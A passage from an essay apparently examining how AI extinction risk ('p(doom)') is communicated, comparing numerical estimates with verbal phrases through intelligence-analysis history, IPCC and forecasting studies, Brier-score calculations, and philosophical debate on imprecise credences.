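Reports can also get an estimate's time period wrong. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, but Shendruk reports the estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also pairs the percentage with the earlier date, perhaps because Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade. That mistake turns a warning about ten years into a much more urgent one about four. Leaving out the percentage wouldn't have prevented it, since a reporter can just as easily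 shorten the period in "AI might kill us within ten years".

According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would a failed safety inspection, because almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. No one has carried out such an inspection, but they aren't wrong to be alarmed. If Boeing's head of safety sincerely believed that a new aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, most passengers would refuse to board, and learning that he had no data and was relying on his judgement would hardly reassure them.

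If researchers use 10% to mean only "I have no idea", they are at fault, and they are doing what Ed did with the supervolcano. Someone who would say 10% about any frightening thing he doesn't understand isn't reporting how likely he thinks this one is. False authority is therefore a real drawback of giving a figure, especially for people with impressive job titles. Saying "I'm pessimistic" avoids suggesting a calculation, but it still draws on the speaker's reputation, and it leaves listeners to guess how pessimistic the speaker is.

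### Ambiguity, double counting and fatalism

Some of the harshest critics of p(doom) are people who think the danger is real. One of them wrote on LessWrong that the term is a dumb meme, partly because it causes misunderstandings like the one between Alice and Bob, who meant different things by "doom". Commenters answered that people can define "doom" when they use it, and that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague than "my p(doom) is 50%". The critic replied that the problem is ambiguous statements that look exact, and that openly vague ones are fine because everyone can see that they are vague.

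This distinction is fair, but words can also look more exact than they are. During the September episode, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could possibly be similarly bad. Marks's phrase contains no number, yet two people could easily agree with it while picturing different futures. "Optimistic about AI" is worse, because it may not refer to an event at all. Leaving out the number doesn't remove the ambiguity, which comes from the description of the outcome.

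A number can still show that two people's views are very far apart, even if nobody has defined what it measures. The host of a podcast about AI risk told the critic that more than a third of his guests either won't accept the question or give an answer that he considers wild, such as 0.1%. He found a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and the policy writer Dean Ball much easier to follow once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Having heard the rest of the argument, the host thought that their disagreement over policy came from their disagreement over the odds, though different definitions could in principle produce even that gap. He concedes that the question may yield only about one bit of information, enough to show whether a guest's answer is between 10% and 90% or far outside that range.

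The same critic objects that exchanging figures leads people to count the same evidence twice, as with the guesses about beans in a jar. *Eight reasons* describes how this could happen with a new threat such as mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. A respected thinker casually suggests 5%. A few colleagues read it and settle near 5%, others defer to the group, and soon 5% is the moderate position. If the first person had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

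One commenter thought the critic had exaggerated the problem, because an outside view can include more than an average of other people's opinions. His own estimate draws on historical comparisons, such as what happened when humans met Neanderthals and how early governments kept their standing armies from staging coups. If two people use the same comparison, pooling their estimates still counts it twice, but neither has copied the other's estimate.

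Moods spread this way too. A newcomer to an office where everyone is frightened may become frightened, and the next newcomer then meets one more frightened colleague. A number is probably easier to copy exactly, but the influence of other people's views on it is also easier to correct for. A survey can ask people for their own estimate before showing them anyone else's, then ask again and measure the change, which nobody knows how to do with answers like "fairly worried".

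The critic also objects that giving a number is fatalistic, because it treats a choice as something to forecast. The critic asks readers for the probability that they will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, and the natural response is to decide whether to say it. Forecasts can also affect the outcome. If a man tells his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years, she may take it as a sign that he isn't committed and answer with 14%, and he may then raise his own figure. When company heads predict that their rivals will never slow down, they make it less likely that anyone will.

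A commenter replied that he could perfectly well put the chance of his saying "Zimbabwe" near zero, since he was alone and typing. As for AI, he thought that the difference between his best and worst possible choices would change the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. For most people that seems right, and a forecast that includes their own efforts is no odder than a voter's forecast of an election. (Others on the forum think this understates an individual's influence, because many similar people are making the same choice.)

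But the reply doesn't work for everyone who gives a p(doom). When Dario Amodei says that there is a 25% chance of things going really badly, he is partly predicting what his own company will do. Listeners would learn more from two estimates, one assuming that the companies continue as they are and one assuming that they slow down. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that such estimates are harder to give for AI than for asteroids. With an asteroid, one can ask what will happen if nobody acts. But AI exists only if people build it, and the companies building it work on controlling it anyway because customers want products that do as they are told. The speaker therefore has to say which course of action the estimate assumes.

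Like a number, "I'm optimistic" needs to come with the conditions it depends on. An executive who is counting on careful regulation could say that she is optimistic if governments act and pessimistic if they don't. That would remove most of the fatalism without using a number.

### What is the exchange for?

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what people hope to achieve by what he calls the ritual exchange of such estimates. He says that helping someone make a decision is only one of many uses for forecasts. People predict football results to make conversation. Others want attention, or a reputation like that of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who heavily advertised his more successful predictions. Nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast of extinction, but someone who puts the chance at 10% can go for years without being proved wrong.

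Harford's main example is a maker of mainframe computers that had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because the company hadn't asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. An accurate p(doom) could be useless in the same way, because somebody who knew the risk was exactly 10% wouldn't know whether to worry about engineered viruses or about systems that escape their makers' control.

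That is a good argument for asking further questions, but it doesn't show that the figure is a bad place to start. One LessWrong commenter who shares some of the critic's dislike of p(doom) has noticed that many researchers seem cheerful and rarely mention how bad they think the situation is. If someone asks them how high the risk is, they say "high", which is also what a climate scientist would say about climate change. When asked for a p(doom), they usually reveal how serious they think the situation is, even if they first complain about the question. Similarly, Pinker could compare Alexander's estimate with the betting odds on a presidential nomination only because Alexander had given a number.

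The level of risk can also affect a decision. Gowers writes that he put off studying the subject partly because of what he might have to do about it. He wonders whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He could hardly have asked himself the same question about "some risk", since he would have agreed all along that there was some.

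If exchanging figures is a ritual, so is professing cautious optimism, which commits the speaker to even less. Harford seems more interested in forecasts that can be checked. He describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of forecasters' accuracy, in which AI systems estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. The smaller disasters may happen, so people can see how good the forecasts are, although the terrorism data are a reason for caution about extending the results to the largest ones. The systems currently put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Extinction would kill that tenth too, so their figure for extinction by 2050 must also be below 5%. Hubinger gives more than 10% for a period that ends fourteen years earlier, so at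 least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong.

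## What is lost when words replace numbers?

Critics of p(doom) often suggest describing the danger in words instead. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have reported probabilities in words for decades, and psychologists have tested how readers interpret those words.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook his questioner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that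 had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

The board members had worked on the text together and thought they agreed. If they had written down percentages, they would have found their disagreement before the estimate went out. People who sign a joint statement about AI can make the same mistake, since someone who puts the probability of disaster at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% can both call it "a serious risk".

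Ten years later President Kennedy misunderstood a similar phrase. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount that his military chiefs privately gave a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told him in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. If he had been given the number, he might still have gone ahead, but he would have known that his advisers expected the plan to fail.

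Kent tried to solve the problem by giving the words numerical meanings. On his scale "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%. He had started with eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. He reserved "possible", without a modifier, for events whose odds an analyst couldn't estimate, and he wanted to ban phrases like "serious possibility", which imply odds without stating them. By his rule, someone who has no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is could call it possible, but someone who calls it "a meaningful risk" would have to give a figure.

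Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he nicknamed the poets, thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he chose his words. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it.

Respondents to a CIA survey of 41 expressions agreed fairly well about "likely" and "probable", but not about "possible", "might" or "we believe". People in policy offices also consistently gave the expressions lower probabilities than intelligence analysts did, the same gap Kent had come across. More recently, Kucharski collected over 150,000 judgements from more than 5,000 people who took an online quiz. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that they disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40–50% chance. Warnings about AI rely heavily on words like "possible"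 and "might".

### Readers with and without a key

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes a key to the probability terms in its reports. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people thirteen sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them slightly altered, and asked what probability the scientists had meant. One group saw only the words, and another could also open the key at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each term. The table gives the median answers, with the first two groups combined and the last two combined.

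| Term | IPCC meaning | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |

Without a numerical range, the typical reader thought that "very unlikely" and "unlikely" meant the same thing, and a quarter of readers thought that "very likely" meant less than 70%. Some of the confusion about the negative terms may come from double negatives, such as heat waves being very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. But readers also underestimated "very likely", which appeared in plainer sentences.

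*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, describes a later, larger study with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the study collected almost 11,000 responses, and that people in every sample took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Putting the numerical range next to the word helped in every sample.

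A key helps much less when readers have to look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 volunteers eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probability the analysts could have meant. They compared each answer with the official range. If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a reader says 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

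Volunteers who saw only the words gave interpretations that overlapped with the official range by 32% on average. The overlap rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the word, but only to 39% when they could click through to a table and 40% when they could hover over the word to see the range. Fewer than half of those given these options ever clicked or hovered, and even those who did reached only 44% with the table and 49% with hovering. Volunteers understood "unlikely" worst of the four terms.

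Paul Christiano put his figures in a note at the end of his statement on joining OpenAI's nonprofit board, and the news reports left them out. In this respect his statement resembles the version with the separate table. If he had written "a meaningful risk (about 15% over three years)", a reporter would have had to deliberately cut the number.

When a speaker gives both a word and a number, the number seems to convey most of the meaning. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people understood numerical ranges as intended better than words, whether or not a word came with the range. The order of the word and number also matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a comparison of "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)".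 People who saw the word first tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the range of outcomes or beyond it, which rarely or never happen. People who saw the number first were about as likely to guess too high as too low.

### The same word in different fields

A word's meaning also depends on what the speaker is used to. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, ten of nineteen professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would slide. That usage is reasonable among people who would never ski a slope with an 8% chance of burying them, but an IPCC author who used "likely" for 8% would badly mislead readers.

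As one LessWrong commenter noticed, AI researchers and climate scientists may mean different things when they call a risk "high". The climate scientist may be nearly certain of serious damage that most people will survive, while the AI researcher may mean a 10% or an 80% chance that nobody will survive. A listener who has heard "high risk" from many scientists has no way to tell that the AI researcher is using a different scale.

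"Likely" can also mean typical. In the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) describes showing people a forecast of a highway's cost. The middle range of costs had only a 16% chance, yet 79% of participants called it likely. Few called the costs at either end likely, although each end also had a 16% chance. So somebody who says that AI will "likely" bring a mix of good and bad may only mean that this is the most typical future she can imagine.

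### Words that point up and words that point down

A phrase about probability also directs attention to one of the outcomes. "There is some chance" makes a listener think of the event happening, while "it is doubtful" makes them think of it not happening, even if both speakers have the same probability in mind. Teigen calls this property directionality. He and Wibecke Brun tested for it by asking people to continue a sentence after the word "because". People completed "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because" with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. They completed "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because" with reasons against one, such as new oil fields.

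In an earlier study, Teigen asked people to compare two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked who had been more right, and two thirds chose the first. The forecaster who seemed to think the event less likely got more credit for predicting it, because "possible" directs attention to the chance that it will happen.

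Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that direction also affects decisions. According to Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of helping as when its effect was described as "quite uncertain". A control group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

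Two researchers who both put extinction from AI at 10% could therefore have opposite effects on an audience, even if they agree about everything and neither lies. One might say "There is some chance that AI will kill everyone," which invites people to imagine how it could happen and sounds like a call to act. The other might say "It's doubtful that AI will kill everyone," which sounds like advice to stop worrying.

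The IPCC recommends "unlikely" for low probabilities instead of positive terms such as "a small probability". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, tested that choice in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought there was less scientific consensus behind an outcome when the wording was negative. Teigen adds that people tend to disregard outcomes that scientists call unlikely. This is surprising given the earlier results, in which readers gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" numbers that were too high. The two errors don't cancel out, because somebody who hears that extinction is unlikely may overestimate a 3% risk when asked for a figure and still ignore it when deciding what to do.

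Teigen thinks psychologists have unfairly treated words as poor substitutes for numbers. Listeners hear a recommendation in the choice of phrase, and he argues that this makes words in some ways more informative than numbers for decisions. A patient who hears that a treatment has some possibility of helping can guess that the doctor favours it. This works because the patient and the doctor usually want the same thing. The head of an AI company and a member of the public may accept very different levels of risk, so the public needs to know the odds separately from the company head's opinion of them. Neel Nanda gave both a figure and his opinion of it.

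Figures have a direction too, since a 10% chance of extinction sounds worse than a 90% chance of avoiding it. But anyone can work out one figure from the other by subtraction, whereas a listener who hears only "doubtful" can't tell whether the speaker would also have agreed that there was "some chance".

People often leave out probability when they talk about danger. When Teigen and his colleagues asked why activities such as mountain climbing are risky, people answered that you *can* fall and be killed. They always mentioned how bad the harm was, but they mentioned how likely or frequent it was in fewer than about 15% of cases. When Teigen showed people test results for a set of computer batteries and asked how long one "can" last, they tended to pick a time near the top of the range. Someone who says "AI could kill us all" is likewise describing the worst case without saying how likely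 it is.

### Why speakers choose words anyway

People mostly prefer to express their own uncertainty in words but to receive other people's in numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990) called this the preference paradox in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*. In a review of health research, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, most participants in ten of twelve samples preferred numbers, either alone or with words. This preference is reasonable, because the average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% in some studies to 21% in others.

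Speakers also have reasons to prefer words. According to Budescu, words feel more natural to them, and most people avoid exact figures for fear of suggesting false precision. Words also let a group publish without settling its disagreements, which is partly why the IPCC uses them. And a speaker who uses words is harder to prove wrong. Someone who wrote in 2026 that AI "may well" cause a catastrophe by 2036 could claim to have been right whatever happened, which is the kind of fudging Kent accused the poets of. This vagueness makes things harder for listeners, who have to decide whether to buy the insurance or pass the law.

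In a 2022 review, Teigen notes that listeners' preference for numbers is weaker when nobody knows the probabilities precisely, which is the case for AI.

There is also some evidence that giving numbers harms the judgement of the people who give them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, contrary to the common fear that numbers make decision makers reckless. But those who had to produce the numbers became more overconfident, especially if they were already poor forecasters. A researcher who resists naming a p(doom) may therefore be protecting her judgement as well as her reputation. Because numbers benefit listeners, these results suggest training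 the people who give them.

### How much accuracy rounding costs

Even if everyone agreed on what each word meant, words would still lose detail, because each covers a range of probabilities. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers gave percentages for 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

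The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. They then replaced every forecast with the midpoint of a verbal category and scored it again. With two categories, every forecast below 50% became 25% and every forecast above it became 75%. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

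| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |
| three | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| seven, equally wide | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| seven, official US scale of 2015 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

A few questions are enough to inflate the superforecasters' average loss from rounding. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, she scores 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The superforecasters' median loss with two categories was 142%, still the largest of any group, because their forecasts had the most detail to lose.

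Calling yourself an optimist or a pessimist about AI is roughly the two-category case, which loses the most accuracy for every group. Seven words with fixed meanings preserve nearly all the accuracy of ordinary forecasters, provided the reader knows the scale and uses it. Friedman and colleagues measured only the loss from rounding, and any misreading like those in the IPCC experiments would add to it.

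The results are mixed for forecasts near zero, the range that matters most for AI. Rounding all forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range made the superforecasters clearly less accurate. Across all forecasters, it made the average score slightly worse but the median score slightly better. So the difference between 3% and 7% probably means something when it comes from a very good forecaster, but may not mean much from an ordinary one. An hour of training helped people make finer distinctions, but neither education nor skill with numbers made much difference once the researchers accounted for how accurate people were.

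Seven categories also group together people who disagree strongly about AI. With seven equal categories, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, at 0.38%, and an AI expert at 12% would both fall into the lowest one and be recorded as its midpoint, 7%. On the official US scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, so an analyst who followed it would have to describe Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction as very unlikely. Alex Turner's estimate of a one-in-three chance that everyone dies would count as "unlikely", and few people would guess from that word that his estimate is so high.

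### What a misreading costs

The Brier score can also put a price on a single misunderstanding. Suppose a researcher's credence in an AI catastrophe is 3%, and assume for the sake of the calculation that 3% is right. A listener who hears the figure and adopts it has an expected score of

0.03 × (1 − 0.03)² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.0291.

If the researcher says "unlikely" and the listener takes this to mean 20%, the expected score becomes

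0.03 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.97 × 0.2² = 0.0580.

The misunderstanding has doubled the expected error. The increase, 0.0289, is the square of the gap between 20% and 3%, and any misreading adds the square of its gap in the same way. The 20% figure is a reasonable guess at what a listener might hear. Wintle and colleagues' volunteers put "unlikely" at 22% on average when they saw it on its own and at 29% when they saw it in a sentence. If the listener takes it to mean 33%, like the median reader in the first IPCC experiment, the expected score rises to 0.1191, about four times what it was when the number was stated.

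The Brier score is a poor guide when probabilities are very small and stakes are very large. If the true chance of extinction is 0.1% and a listener thinks it is 1%, her expected score is worse by 0.009², or 0.000081. This is about 350 times smaller than the penalty for hearing 3% as 20%, and nobody would notice it in a forecasting tournament. But her estimate implies 80 million expected deaths instead of 8 million.

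The score penalizes equal gaps in percentage points equally. Mistaking 45% for 62% worsens the score by 0.0289, and so does mistaking 3% for 20%. But the first mistake raises the estimate of expected deaths by about 38%, while the second makes it nearly seven times as large. This limits what the rounding study can show about extinction. Rounding forecasts to seven official categories made the average score only 0.7% worse, but the smallest probabilities could still be off by a factor of ten, and those errors would matter most for deciding how much to spend on AI safety.

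### One question that sorts people

Even a rough figure can help you learn where someone stands on AI risk. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong post by someone whose own figure is about 80%, gives the example of asking an employee of a leading AI company for theirs. If the employee says less than 1%, the writer would explain why people are worried. If the employee says 80%, the two already agree about the danger and can discuss what someone in that job should do. A commenter adds that people at under 1%, 20% and over 90% are so different that a quick way to tell them apart is too useful to give up.

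General statements don't distinguish well between the three. "I'm concerned about AI risk" could come from any of them, and "I'm optimistic" could come from either of the first two.

The writer goes too far in assuming that anyone below 1% probably doesn't know the arguments. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent months hearing them from AI experts, and most still ended up below 1%. A low figure doesn't show why someone reached it. The post accepts much of this, since it recommends following up with an open "why?" and says the figure isn't very useful between people who both know the basics.

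Sorting people doesn't require a precise estimate either. An interviewer could ask whether the chance is below 1%, between 1% and 50%, or higher, and learn most of what the commenter wants to know. This would suit people who feel that a single figure is too precise. But the options need numbers. If they were "negligible", "serious" and "very high", one person might call 2% negligible and another serious.

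### How far the experiments apply to AI

The volunteers in the rounding study made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The results held for the longer forecasts in the study, but those still looked only months ahead, and none of the questions ran for several years. The volunteers also all answered in percentages, so the researchers had to simulate the effect of words by rounding. Quite possibly, nobody can tell a 5% risk of extinction by 2050 from a 10% risk, in which case calling both "unlikely" would make forecasts about AI no less accurate. It would still hide the fact that one speaker thinks extinction is twice as likely as the other does, whether or not either has good grounds.

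The reading experiments carry over better to AI risk, because whether a listener understands 3% as 3% doesn't depend on how far off the event is. But those experiments mostly compared readers' answers with an official scale, and AI researchers have no agreed scale for "meaningful" or "high". (The IPCC and the intelligence agencies also rate how good their evidence is, separately from how likely the event is.) Christiano's statement would allow a small version of the experiment, since he gave both a phrase and his figures. Somebody could show people only the phrase, ask what chance they think he had in mind for the next three years, and compare their answers with his figure of 15%.

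## Is a general level of confidence the truer report of a vague belief?

People who refuse to give a probability of AI catastrophe usually say that nobody can know the answer. They could make the stronger claim that their own belief is too vague to express as a number. If a researcher's belief is that vague, "10%" misreports it, and "fairly confident that things will go well" may be more accurate.

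### Beliefs without a number

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Elga uses the example to show how natural it is to answer that no exact figure is right. Nobody has statistics on such bags, and 54% looks no better than 18% or 91%.

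Elga rejects that answer, but many philosophers accept it. Isaac Levi thought that on some evidence a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", and James Joyce argues that an imprecise credence is the proper response to unspecific evidence. In their view, even someone with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on 54% given the same evidence. One example in this debate is a nuclear attack on an American city this century, and AI catastrophe seems at least as good an example.

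A person can also have an exact credence but be bad at identifying it, which Levi considered a different and less interesting problem than having a vague belief. When Paul Christiano warned in 2023 that he might say 50% one day and 66% the next, he could have been describing either problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a way to tell whether someone is undecided between two bets or values them equally. Suppose a woman can't choose between winning $100 if a fair coin lands heads and winning $100 if Congress passes a certain AI law next year. If her credence in the law were exactly 50%, raising the coin's prize to $101 would make her choose the coin. If she still can't choose, "50%" doesn't accurately describe her belief.

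### A committee in one head

Levi and Joyce represent a vague belief as a set of probabilities. Joyce, who credits the image to Elga, pictures the set as a committee inside one person's head. Each member has exact credences and revises them on new evidence in the usual way. The person definitely believes only what all the members agree on. If their credences in an AI catastrophe run from 5% to 30%, she definitely thinks a catastrophe is less likely than not, but she has no definite view on whether the chance is above 10%.

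Ordinary reasoning can produce such a set even from exact numbers. Suppose she gives 60% to superintelligence arriving by 2040 and 50% to safety methods not being ready by then, and expects a catastrophe only if both happen. If the two are unrelated, the risk is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. But they may well be related, since fast progress would leave less time for safety work, or might speed that work up. If she has no idea how they are connected, she can say only that the risk lies between 10% and 50%. It can't be more than the smaller of her two figures, and since the figures add up to 110%, the two events must overlap by at least 10 points.

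People also make choices that don't fit any single set of probabilities. In a problem from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely, but they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. Someone who thinks the chance of blue is anywhere from zero to two thirds, and who dislikes unknown odds, can consistently make both choices. This is only modest evidence for imprecise belief, because some experiments have found the pattern less common than people assumed, and those who show it may just suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

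Levi thought sets of probabilities were also the right way to represent a group that disagrees. On the board that approved Sherman Kent's phrase "serious possibility", some members put the odds at 20% and others at 80%. An average of 50% would have described a view that perhaps none of them held.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that people with imprecise credences can't explain how they should act. Suppose a woman has a credence *p* that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A costs her $10 if it rains and wins her $15 if it doesn't. Bet B does the reverse. Her expected gains in dollars are

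Bet A: 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 15 − 25*p*

Bet B: 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10.

Bet A is worth taking if *p* is below 60%, and Bet B if *p* is above 40%. Every value of *p* meets at least one of those conditions, so a person with an exact credence will always take at least one bet. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever the weather.

Now suppose her credence in rain is a range from 10% to 80%. Her committee values Bet A at anything from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and Bet B at anything from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. The members disagree about each bet, so she seems free to refuse Bet A and then Bet B. But if she refuses both, she passes up a certain $5, even though she knew from the start that both offers were coming. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

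She could follow a rule that prevents her from refusing both bets, such as betting according to the middle of her range, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to her, and she is using the kind of precise probability she wanted to avoid. Or she could resolve to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga replies that she cares only about money, and the money at stake in Bet B is the same whether or not she was offered Bet A, so he finds it mysterious that her earlier refusal should bind her.

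Elga mentioned one rule that does work, but he wrongly thought it could let her refuse both bets. The rule, which Sahlin and Weirich defend in *Unsharp sharpness*, is to judge each option cautiously, by the worst expected result that any committee member gives it. If she has taken Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees $5, while stopping there could mean an expected loss of $5, so she would add it. If she has refused Bet A, Bet B on its own could mean an expected loss of $7.50, so she would refuse that too. Looking ahead, she is choosing between $5 and nothing, so she takes Bet A. Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument fails against this rule. The rule still has a drawback for anyone who studies a danger, because it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning relevant information.

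Others question whether refusing both bets is so bad. Levi accepted that a rational person might do it. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes too much about what rational choice over time requires. Elga admits that he has no further argument for anyone who doesn't find refusing both bets absurd.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem goes away if an imprecise credence is vague in the way "bald" is vague. This could work if no fact settles which exact credence the woman has, but every candidate would require her to take at least one of the bets. She should then definitely take at least one, although it is indefinite which.

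The dispute affects altruistic decisions as well as small wagers. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 forum post named after Elga's paper, endorses his conclusion and uses it to dismiss an argument, based on imprecise credences, that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another. If a donor's committee can't agree on whether a grant for AI safety does more good than harm, she may have no reason either to make the grant or to refuse it.

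Even if Elga's argument is right, it shows only that a perfectly rational person would have a number, not that a real person answering a reporter has one. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI says that he doesn't know what his probabilities of extinction are. The argument may give him a reason to form them, particularly if he has a string of related decisions to make, but until he does, "I don't know" is an honest answer.

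### Learning something and becoming less sure

Roger White's objection is about learning. In his example, a friend knows whether a certain foreign town has a railway station, and you have no idea. She paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the true statement ("station" or "no station") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "station" showing. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

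Before looking, you were exactly 50% confident of heads. Now you see "station". If the town does have a station, that word is on the heads side, so the coin has landed heads. Someone who was 90% sure of the station should therefore now be 90% sure of heads, and someone who was 10% sure of the station should be 10% sure of heads. If your credence in the station is the whole range from 0 to 100%, your credence in heads spreads from exactly 50% to that whole range. The same would have happened if "no station" had come up. Philosophers call this widening "dilation".

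This seems absurd, because seeing which side landed up appears to give you no evidence about heads. It also conflicts with the appealing principle of Reflection, which says that your credence today should match what you expect it to be tomorrow. Before the toss, you know that your credence in heads will spread, yet it is still exactly 50%. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that anyone who combines Joyce's account with Reflection can end up with inconsistent beliefs.

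Defenders answer that each member of the committee follows the principle perfectly. The member who is 90% sure of the station expects to be at 90% or 10% on heads, with equal chances, which averages to 50%. The committee's range is the same after either result, but the members' places within it depend on the result. This kind of result is also not unique to imprecise credence. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories allows a rational person to become less opinionated as she gathers evidence.

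These answers largely remove the charge of irrationality. News about AI can widen a range in a similar way. Suppose a company postpones releasing a new model. One member of the committee that represents a woman's belief takes this as a sign that companies have become careful, and lowers its estimate of the risk. Another thinks the company must have found something frightening, and raises its estimate. Her range widens even though she has learned something, and she hasn't made a mistake.

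The width of a range is a poor measure of how much somebody knows. A range may be wide because evidence is scarce or because plentiful evidence conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other.

The widest range, 0–100%, has a different problem because evidence can't change it. Suppose a new finding is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. After updating on that finding, a range of 10–80% would rise to about 31–94%. A range of 0–100% would stay the same, because credences of 0 and 100% don't move and the updated credences in between still cover every value between them. If "anybody's guess" literally meant this range, a person who said it about AI extinction could never become more or less worried, whatever happened. But most people who say it would be alarmed by some findings and reassured by others, so they already hold a narrower belief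 than they admit.

### The same 10%, held differently

People who favour exact credences need another way to distinguish a well-informed 10% from a wild guess of 10%, and they usually rely on resilience.

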